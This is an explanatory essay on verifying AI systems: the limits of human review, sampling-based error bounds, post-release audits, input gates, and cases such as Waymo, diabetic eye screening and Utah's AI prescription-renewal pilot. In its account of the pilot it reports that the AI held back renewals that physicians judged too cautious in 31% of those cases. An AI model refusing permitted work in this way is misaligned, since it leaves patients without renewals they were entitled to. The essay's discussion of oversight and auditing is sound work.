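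Giving reviewers real discretion may not help, because people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm only if staff correct it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

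Green's main worry is that a rule requiring human oversight gives false assurance. An agency can justify adopting a poor system by saying that someone is watching it, then blame that person when it fails. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

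The newer experiments mostly support Green's view that reviewers miss errors, and they cast doubt on whether warning reviewers about automation bias is enough. The physicians in Pakistan had practised evaluating AI output and still did worse when it was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects how design and working context cause the bias.

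Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, give evidence that any proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. His evidence requirement means an agency would have to measure the cost rule's q before claiming that benefit from oversight. It seems reasonable to ask the same of a private company.

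### Responsibility and skill

As well as catching errors, review can make someone accountable for a decision, which matters when the decision affects a particular person. A claimant can question the official who signed a benefit refusal, and that official can reverse it. But this can go wrong, as it did in Detroit. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. An organisation can also assign responsibility without having every item reviewed, by naming the manager who approved the system and who must answer complaints about it.

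Review might also maintain people's skills, which matters if they have to take over when the AI fails. Bainbridge observed that manual skills deteriorate without use and that people come to understand how a process behaves only through practice and feedback. The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand and drew on that experience, which later generations would lack. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

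But her remedy was practice at the job itself, through a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, time on a simulator. Approving somebody else's answers exercises much less of the skill. A company that wants its bookkeepers to stay competent should have them code some invoices without seeing the sorter's choice. At five minutes each, coding 200 invoices a month would take about 17 hours, compared with more than 800 hours to review all 10,000.

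## Measuring the error rate before and after release

When bookkeepers code some invoices without seeing the sorter's choices, the company can also compare their answers with the sorter's and count how often the sorter was wrong. If the company chose those invoices properly, it can use the count to estimate the error rate for thousands of others that nobody will open.

### Drawing and judging the sample

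The company should draw the invoices at random from its real work, so that every invoice the sorter would handle has the same chance of selection. A vendor's demonstration set, or the invoices closest to hand, may be easier than the real work. A random sample also covers differences that nobody has thought of. If 8% of invoices have a second page and the sorter ignores second pages, about 8% of the sample will have one too. If the sorter repeats its mistakes on similar invoices, 300 invoices from ten suppliers are weaker evidence than 300 from 300 suppliers.

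Someone who knows the right account for each invoice then has to judge the sorter's choices. If she sees each choice before deciding for herself and catches only 70% of the errors, a true error rate of 2% will look like 1.4%. Her own mistakes can also make the rate look too high. If she miscodes 1% of invoices, nearly all of those mistakes will look like the sorter's errors, and 2% will look like 3%. Having a second bookkeeper check every disagreement removes most of this overestimate, and it takes little time because disagreements are few.

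*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, adds two conditions to the need for trusted reference answers: the task must recur, and the AI's configuration must stay fixed. Invoice processing easily meets the first condition, but a one-time decision, such as which of two bridge designs to build, does not, and checking a sample cannot replace judging that decision directly.

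### From the observed rate to an upper bound

Suppose the sorter makes no errors on 300 invoices. The observed error rate is zero, but a sorter that averages one error per 200 invoices would still have a 22% chance of the same result. The company needs to know how high the true error rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of no errors in 300 invoices.

The usual answer is the exact binomial bound, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound after the two who published it in 1934. If the sorter makes x errors on n invoices, the upper bound is the error rate p at which x or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

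Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to x

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i invoices out of n. If there are no errors, only the first term is left, and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the *rule of three*, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 invoices have no errors, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%.

Each error raises the bound:

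| Errors in 300 invoices | Observed rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Three errors in 300 items is an observed rate that meets the tolerance of 1 in 100, but it doesn't establish that the sorter meets the tolerance, because the result is also compatible with a true error rate more than twice as high.

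"95% confidence" means that if the company used this method on many systems, the bound would be too low for at most 5% of them. That guarantee weakens if the company tests many systems and keeps the one with the best result. Suppose it tests 20 versions of the sorter's instructions, each on its own 300 invoices, and every version has a true error rate of 1%. The chance that at least one version makes no errors in its test is about 64%. The company should choose its version first, then test it on invoices that played no part in the choice.

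### How many invoices are enough

To show that the error rate is below 1%, the company needs to check at least 299 invoices if it finds no errors, 473 if it finds one, 628 if it finds two, or 773 if it finds three. A good sorter will often fail tests this small. The sorter's true error rate on known suppliers' invoices is 0.5%, half of what the company tolerates, yet it would pass the 299-invoice test only 22% of the time. Its chance of passing rises to 44% with a sample of 1,000, which allows four errors, and to about 79% with a sample of 2,000, which allows 12. At $4 each, 2,000 checks cost $8,000 once, compared with $36,000 every month for reviewing all the known suppliers' invoices.

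The sample also has to cover each kind of invoice the company wants to make a claim about. A random sample of 300 invoices from the whole month would contain about 30 from new suppliers, and even finding no errors in those 30 would only put the upper bound on their error rate at about 10%. New suppliers accounted for almost all of the expected loss, so the company should sample their invoices separately.

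Stricter tolerances require checking many more invoices. To show that fewer than 1 invoice in 10,000 is wrong, the company must check about 30,000 and find no errors. That is three months of its post and would take a bookkeeper 2,500 hours. If one error turns up, the number to check rises to about 47,000.

### Why testing cannot rule out rare disasters

If the company gave an agent access to its bank account, it might want to know that fewer than one invoice in a million leads to a ruinous payment. By the rule of three, it would have to process 3 million invoices without such a payment, which would take 25 years at 10,000 a month.

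Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and one failure would be far too few for a good estimate.

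Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line until it reaches the target. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs so rarely cause failures. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody can check.

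Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that handles one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Much AI work is like this, since a company can run an invoice sorter far faster than invoices arrive. But the calculation requires more than 400 million test inputs, and somebody, such as a bookkeeper, has to work out the right answer to each one, which takes just as long however fast the sorter runs.

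*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. This distance is again three divided by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

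That assumes a perfect record. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 deaths would be expected. An 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

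Ten years on, the largest driverless fleets have come close to the first of these distances. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported that Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles with no driver and had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In its data up to March 2026, covering 220.6 million miles, Waymo counted 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. It still does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

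The injury record is strong evidence, and outside researchers have found much the same. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. It also shows how a small sample can differ from the whole. The overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little, it was 4% higher. Whether fewer injuries mean fewer deaths depends on whether the same failures cause both. That is plausible for ordinary collisions but much less so for a failure such as a faulty update that reaches every car on the same day.

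Some safety engineers think Kalra and Paddock set up the problem too pessimistically, since engineers always know something about a car before it goes on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a safety engineering mailing list, argues for asking how much the driving adds to the confidence already gained from design work and earlier tests. Suppose engineers think the odds are 9 to 1 that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate rather than double it. After 100 million miles without a death, the odds rise to about 71 to 1. This method is more realistic and needs fewer miles, but the result depends heavily on the original 9 to 1 odds, which the driving did little to test.

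The bookkeepers' method therefore works for errors that happen often enough to count. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. To guard against the ruinous payment, the company would do better to cap the agent's spending than to keep testing until it felt safe.

### Relying on a total when single items may be wrong

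Some users of AI never need any single output to be right. Suppose the company wants to know what share of last year's 120,000 invoices included a charge for rush delivery, so that it can negotiate with its suppliers. The AI reads all of them and finds such a charge in 30%. Bookkeepers then read a random 1,000 and find one in 27%, while the AI found one in 31% of the same 1,000. The AI overcounts by 4 percentage points in the sample, so the company subtracts 4 from the overall figure:

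30% + (27% − 31%) = 26%

The result is lower than the bookkeepers' own 27% because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher proportion of the kind of invoices the AI flags than the full set did.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. In a 2023 paper of the same name, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the machine-learning system that supplies the predictions. The AI can be biased, and the company doesn't need to know why, because the random sample measures the bias directly.

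A more accurate AI gives a narrower interval. If the AI and the bookkeepers disagree about 6% of the sample, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the bookkeepers' 1,000 answers alone. Without the AI, the bookkeepers would have to read about 3,300 invoices to get the same precision. If they disagreed with the AI about 40% of invoices, the simple correction would be less precise than ignoring the AI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that avoids this by multiplying both of the AI's figures by an adjustable weight. A weight of one gives the calculation above, a weight of zero leaves only the bookkeepers' answers, and a well-chosen weight gives a result at least as precise as either.

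The corrected total doesn't show whether any particular invoice includes a rush charge. If the company billed each supplier for the rush charges the AI had flagged, it would bill some of them wrongly. The same correction also can't be applied to parts of the total, because the AI might overcount by 10 points for one supplier and not at all for another.

### Errors in AI labels can create false findings

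Social scientists now often have AI models label thousands of texts, then use the labels to compare groups. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the AI labels with the one from human labels.

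The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Each figure is the average of two error rates. With labels from GPT-4o, the best performer, the researchers found a difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none, and they missed or reversed 36% of the differences that human labels did show. The smallest models were hardly better than random labels, which would have led to a wrong conclusion 53% of the time.

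On one task, labels with an accuracy score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. To see how this can happen, suppose an AI labels 1,000 sentences from each of two parties, and 20% of each party's sentences are about the economy. It labels one party's sentences perfectly but wrongly marks 60 of the other party's as economic. It labels 97% of all the sentences correctly, yet it reports 26% for one party and 20% for the other. That difference would be statistically significant on a standard test. Errors spread evenly over both parties would have distorted the comparison far less.

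Researchers can easily mislead through their choice of model and prompt, even unintentionally. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, Baumann and colleagues could produce one with some combination of model and prompt. Using only the seven best models, they could still do so for 70%. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only the one that gave the desired result is doing the same thing as the company that tests 20 sorters and keeps the one that scored best by luck. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

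The 31% figure should be read with some caution because it counts a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even when the two estimates were close. False positives were most common near that threshold, at almost 70%. The models are also of the GPT-4o generation, and current ones would probably do better. But as the two-party example shows, an AI that is right 97% of the time can still mislead, so it is still necessary to check where a better model's errors fall.

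Using only 100 human labels and discarding the AI labels kept false positives to about 10%, while mixing human and AI labels without a correction left them at 30% to 40%. Two correction methods closely related to prediction-powered inference brought false positives down to the intended level but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This increase is less serious than it looks, because a few human labels are often not enough to tell whether there is a difference, and using AI labels without a correction had hidden that uncertainty.

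### Audits after release

The result from a validation sample goes out of date as suppliers change their invoices and the mix of invoices shifts. Each week, bookkeepers can code a random audit sample of 100 released invoices and raise an alarm if the sorter got four or more wrong.

If the true error rate is still 1%, four or more errors will turn up in about 2% of weeks, which is roughly one false alarm a year. If the rate has risen to 3%, the alarm goes off in only about 35% of weeks. The company would wait almost three weeks on average to find out, and the sorter would make about 46 extra errors a week in the meantime.

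The company can choose a more sensitive alarm or pay for a larger sample:

| Invoices checked each week | Alarm at | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Chance of catching a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 errors | 8% of weeks | 58% |
| 100 | 4 errors | 2% of weeks | 35% |
| 400 | 9 errors | 2% of weeks | 85% |

A company that can't make 400 checks a week could make 100 and apply the nine-error alarm to each four-week total. It would have the same 85% chance of catching the rise, but only at the end of the month. A weekly alarm at four errors would have about an 82% chance of catching the rise within four weeks and might catch it earlier, but it would also raise more false alarms. The better choice depends on how much damage a bad month can do.

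Audits of this size are much better at catching a sudden, large rise in the error rate than a gradual one. If an invoice redesign pushed the error rate to 10%, the four-error alarm would go off in the first week more than 99% of the time. An alarm doesn't show the cause, so somebody then has to read the failed invoices and look for what they have in common.

Complaints from suppliers can't replace the audit, because a supplier whose invoice was coded to the wrong account but paid on time has no reason to complain. Bookkeepers should code the audit invoices blind, as they did for the validation sample.

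### New versions need new tests

The bound from a validation sample applies only to the configuration the company tested. Changing the model, its instructions or the documents it can consult creates a different sorter, even if the vendor keeps the same product name. Baumann and colleagues found that, for almost every hypothesis, some combinations of model and prompt gave the right conclusion and others the wrong one. A new version can also make fewer errors overall but more on one kind of invoice.

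Retesting can cost less than the first test. The company can run both versions on the same 10,000 invoices and have bookkeepers judge only those where the two disagree. Judging 200 such invoices would cost $800, compared with $40,000 for all 10,000. Suppose the new version is right on 110 of the 200, the old one on 70 and neither on 20. The new version makes 40 fewer errors, so if the old version's error rate was 2%, the new one's is about 1.6%. But any uncertainty in the old rate carries over to the new one, because the bookkeepers never see the errors that both versions share. They should also look closely at the 70 invoices that only the old version got right, in case most of them come from the same few suppliers.

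Waymo's record has the same problem on a larger scale, because it combines miles driven by many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison, and that it judges each new release by a separate safety process before deploying it. Its 271 million miles are therefore best read as a record of how well the company develops and approves releases. They support confidence in the next release only if Waymo keeps to the same process and the changes are similar to earlier ones.

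Regulators have had to decide when an update needs their approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects a new submission when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its AI every few months could therefore have to make repeated submissions. To avoid this, a 2022 law allows manufacturers to file a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as each one passes the tests in the plan. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems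 that keep learning after release do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in the original one.

Under these plans, the regulator reviews the method for testing updates rather than each update, much as the invoice company checks the sorter rather than each invoice. The plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on scans from more hospitals. They work less well when a product depends on another company's general-purpose model, which may change in ways the manufacturer neither chose nor knows about.

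The invoice company could write its own plan on a single page. The plan would list the changes the company expects, how many invoices bookkeepers will judge after each change, and how many errors would lead the company to keep the old version. Keeping the old version is possible only if it is still available, and vendors of AI models regularly retire old versions. The company should therefore find out how much notice it will get, and have enough bookkeepers to code invoices by hand if a replacement fails the test.

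## Narrowing the inputs and controlling the setting

The company can decide which kinds of invoice the sorter will handle, test it on those, and send it no others. This is easier than testing it on every kind that might arrive. Engineers have used this method in some of the best-known cases of machines acting without anyone checking each decision, including eye screening and driverless taxis.

### From operating conditions to escalation

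The company first writes down its operating conditions in terms that someone can check before the sorter gives an answer. "A typed PDF in English, in dollars, from a supplier with at least three earlier invoices" is much better than "ordinary invoices", because two bookkeepers could disagree about what is ordinary.

An entry gate then tests each invoice against those conditions. A lookup in the supplier database shows whether the supplier is known, and a small program can identify the language. Listing what the gate admits is safer than listing what it refuses, because this also keeps out inputs that nobody thought to ban. For example, a spreadsheet listing forty purchases would get past a gate that refuses only handwritten and foreign invoices, but not one that admits only typed PDFs.

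The company also limits the sorter to picking one of 200 existing accounts for each invoice. The sorter can't open a new account, change a supplier's bank details or pay anyone. The worst it can do with an admitted invoice is pick the wrong account, and a bookkeeper can estimate what that would cost.

A person has to handle every input the gate rejects. If it rejects 1,000 invoices a month, coding them at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. If nobody plans for those hours, the rejected invoices pile up and managers come under pressure to relax the gate's criteria.

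Narrowing the inputs keeps later invoices similar to those in the validation sample, so the measured error rate still applies. It also lets the company list most of the ways the system can fail. Bookkeepers can test the gate separately by feeding it 300 invoices it should refuse and counting how many get through.

Restricting the sorter's inputs leaves more invoices to code by hand. Admitting only known suppliers sends 1,000 of the 10,000 invoices to the bookkeepers, at $4,000 a month, which is far less than the sorter's mistakes on them would cost. A further restriction may not be worth adding. If 8% of the known suppliers' invoices have two pages, excluding those would send the bookkeepers 720 more, at $2,880 a month. The sorter's mistakes on all 9,000 invoices from known suppliers cost only about $180, so the company should let it code the two-page invoices and accept the errors.

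### What a leaky gate does to the error rate

Some inputs that don't belong will get through. A language detector may take a Polish invoice with an English letterhead for an English one. Let e_in be the error rate on inputs that meet the operating conditions, e_out the error rate on inputs that don't, and g the share of admitted inputs that don't belong. The error rate among everything admitted is then:

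(1 − g) × e_in + g × e_out

Suppose the sorter gets 1% of invoices wrong inside its operating conditions and 30% wrong outside them, and 5% of the admitted invoices fall outside those conditions. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%, almost two and a half times the rate the company measured. That 5% of invoices accounts for about 61% of the errors.

Even a good sorter leaves little room for leaks. If it gets wrong only 0.5% of the invoices that belong, the company can meet its tolerance of 1 in 100 only if g stays below about 1.7%.

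The value of g also depends on the share of incoming invoices that are outsiders. Suppose the gate stops 90% of outsiders and never refuses an invoice that belongs. When 10% of incoming invoices are outsiders, one outsider gets in for every 90 invoices that belong, which makes g 1.1% and the error rate about 1.3%. Then the company buys its Polish subsidiary, and outsiders become 40% of incoming invoices. Now four get in for every 60 that belong, which raises g to 6.25% and the error rate to 2.8%, even though the gate and the sorter haven't changed.

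Bookkeepers can estimate g during the weekly audit by noting whether each invoice should have been admitted. This gives an earlier warning than counting errors, because every outsider counts towards g but only 30% of them end up in the wrong account. It is hard to estimate e_out. The company didn't test the sorter on inputs outside its operating conditions, and those inputs may have little in common with each other, so any figure for them is partly a guess.

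### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can lead to blindness without treatment, so people with diabetes need regular screening. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The system was for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and clinics had to use one particular model of camera. The software checked the quality of each photograph and rejected poor ones so the operator could retake them. It could produce only two results: a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in 12 months.

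*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten American primary care sites. Staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures, and an independent reading centre supplied the reference answers. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Poor image quality prevented a result for only about 4% of patients.

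Other clinics found it harder to take pictures that an AI system would accept. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes 11 clinics in Thailand that were using a system from Google. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many nurses had no room they could darken properly, which made the photographs worse. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image was sent to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. The trip could mean a day off work.

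Refusing blurred images was reasonable, since nobody had shown that the system could read them, but the clinics had no good way to deal with so many refusals. The researchers later changed the rules so that an ophthalmologist first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records, which spared some patients the journey.

The best recent evidence is an audit of Google's system after release. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites in southern India between 2019 and 2023. American ophthalmologists graded the photographs of 4,537 patients. The system detected 97.0% of cases of severe retinopathy and correctly ruled it out in 96.4% of the other patients. The few severe cases it missed were still referred because it graded them as moderate.

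That is a good result over four and a half years of ordinary use, and it comes from a random sample rather than a trial with selected patients. But only 146 patients had disease that severe, and the accuracy figures cover just the 3,941 patients whose photographs were good enough to grade. The other 13% needed another kind of examination, so a screening programme has to provide for them as well.

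### Waymo's driverless cars

Carmakers call a driverless car's operating conditions its *operational design domain*. For Waymo's taxis, these include a mapped service area and limits on road type and weather. Waymo has widened them in steps, offering freeway trips to the public only in November 2025, years after it began driverless service on city streets. If a car encounters a situation its software can't resolve, it can send a question to remote staff or pull over.

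Waymo's good crash record comes from driving within those limits. To make the comparison fair, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities. The record is strong evidence about the safety of the next taxi ride in Phoenix, but much weaker evidence about driving on a mountain road in a snowstorm, where Waymo could refuse to drive and a human might not.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how escalation can fail. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and according to the company, they passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. With lights out across much of the city, so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind. Cars stood still at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

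The remote team was large enough to handle unusual events one at a time, such as a single car at a dead traffic light, but a blackout created unusual conditions at thousands of junctions in the same hour. The invoice company would have the same problem if its largest supplier changed its invoice format and the gate rejected all of that supplier's invoices on one morning. An organisation that relies on escalation therefore has to plan for days when many cases are escalated at once, as well as for average days.

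Waymo's cars also failed in a different way, by passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in the United States. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 such cases in the autumn of 2025, at least five of them after the company said it had updated the software. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars that December.

School buses are a normal part of city traffic, so no entry gate would have excluded them. The cars didn't escalate because nothing in the software marked the situation as doubtful. The problem didn't show up in the crash statistics because nobody was hurt. Limiting the operating conditions protects against inputs that somebody has thought to exclude, but a system can still be wrong about inputs well within those conditions.

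### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI chatbot from Doctronic. American law otherwise leaves prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah allowed the pilot through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that suspends particular rules while a company tests a new technology. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, called the pilot a "precedent-shattering milestone" that had alarmed doctors and lawyers.

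The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The AI may renew only medicines on a list of about 190, which includes ibuprofen, vitamin C, antidepressants and blood thinners. It can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine or change a dose. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by video.

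Each request goes through a series of checks:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the medicine and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
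4. The chatbot asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due.

Prescription renewals that are complicated, fall outside the guidelines or involve conflicting information go to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician. According to Medical Economics (2026), each renewal costs $4, and patients whom the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit.

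The first two checks make it harder for someone to obtain another person's medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside team testing the system with deliberate attacks still found potential weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. That seems fair for patients who answer honestly, though a patient who forgets to mention a second medicine gets past the questions as easily as one who lies.

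### Handing over in stages

The agreement plans for physicians to do less as evidence builds up:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one the physicians' reviews are a validation sample and also protect the patients in it. In phase two a bad renewal reaches the pharmacy, but a physician should find it soon afterwards. In phase three the reviews are an audit sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10% of cases are checked in phase two, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000.

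Accounts of the pilot also differ on whether the 250 applies to all medicines together or to each class. The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients overall, but Medical Economics reported at the launch in January that physicians would review 250 decisions in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the agreement so that each group of medicines leaves phase one separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

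The change was a good one, because under a single count physicians could have stopped reviewing blood thinner renewals after seeing only a handful of them, if most of the 250 patients were renewing blood pressure pills. Even within one group, 250 is a modest sample, since finding no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of about 1.2%.

It also makes the handover much slower. Doctronic's list sorts its medicines into at least nine classes, such as heart medicines, mental health and women's health. If those are the groups, 2,250 prescriptions must go through phase one before every group finishes it. The AI completed fewer than 600 in the first nine months. At that pace, the last group would need nearly three years, which is about the longest the state can let a pilot run. The most popular groups would finish far sooner.

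The pilot was still in phase one in April, when state officials answered the medical board, and Fierce Healthcare found the same seven months after the pilot began. The state has not announced a move to phase two for any group in any of its published updates. Unchecked renewals by the AI are therefore still only planned, and all the results so far come from cases in which a physician made the final decision.

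Even with the new count, the agreement has a weakness because it sets no score that Doctronic has to reach. It lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but officials have to decide what is good enough after they have seen the results. A later Utah pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams, has stricter rules. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the company can apply to move on only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the conditions that should stop a prescription.

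The 5–10% review rate in phase three could also be too low for the pilot's present volume. It is plenty for 10,000 renewals a month, but with under 70 a month it would mean seven reviews at most. If 3% of renewals were wrong, seven reviews a month would catch an error in only about one month in five.

### What the pilot's results show

In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. One or the other found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians also reviewed the 28% of cases that the AI did not approve, and judged 69% of those decisions appropriate and 31% too cautious.

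Out of every 100 requests, the AI approved 72. The first physician accepted about 66 of these, the second accepted about four more, and about two remained in doubt. The AI could safely have approved about nine of the 28 requests it held back.

The 91% is a better measure of agreement with doctors than the 97% that Doctronic has presented, because a second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned. That second review could raise the score but never lower it. Even the 91% may be too high. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and if they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view, as reviewers usually do, some will have deferred to it.

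Utah state officials offered a different defence in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board. They said that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a sensible standard for a judgement on which competent doctors differ, but two physicians who read the same incomplete file can agree and both be wrong.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had held back. This aim is understandable, since nine needless escalations in 100 requests burden patients and physicians. But it would also change the system in the middle of its test. Reviews of the cautious version are weak evidence about one that approves more, and the newly approved cases would be the most borderline.

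More recent figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns about 13 renewals.

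A quarter is far below the 72% in the earlier results. Both figures can be right if the 72% counts only requests that reached a decision. The remaining 1,700 or so patients may have given up, asked for medicines that weren't on the list, failed the identity check or gone to a physician. The reason matters because the entry requirements are useful if they screen out risky cases, but are only an obstacle if they stop people who can't photograph a pill bottle. In either case, the automation rate that patients experience is much lower than 72%.

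The 13 flagged renewals don't give a clear error rate, because it is unclear how many renewals physicians reviewed. If they reviewed all of the nearly 600 completed renewals, the rate is about 2%, close to the two or three in 100 that stayed in doubt in the earlier results. If they reviewed fewer, the rate is higher. In phase one, a physician could stop each of these renewals before it reached the pharmacy, but in phase three most of them would go out without a physician seeing them first. Doctronic reports no harm to patients so far, but because physicians reviewed the renewals first, that result reflects their work as well as the AI's. The state is now having ten volunteer clinicians check the company's data.

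### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a physician considers whether the dose is still right, whether side effects have appeared and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without that review could stay on an outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June with similar concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards.

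State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they said the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They also cited the limits on what the AI could do and their power to change or cancel the pilot at any time.

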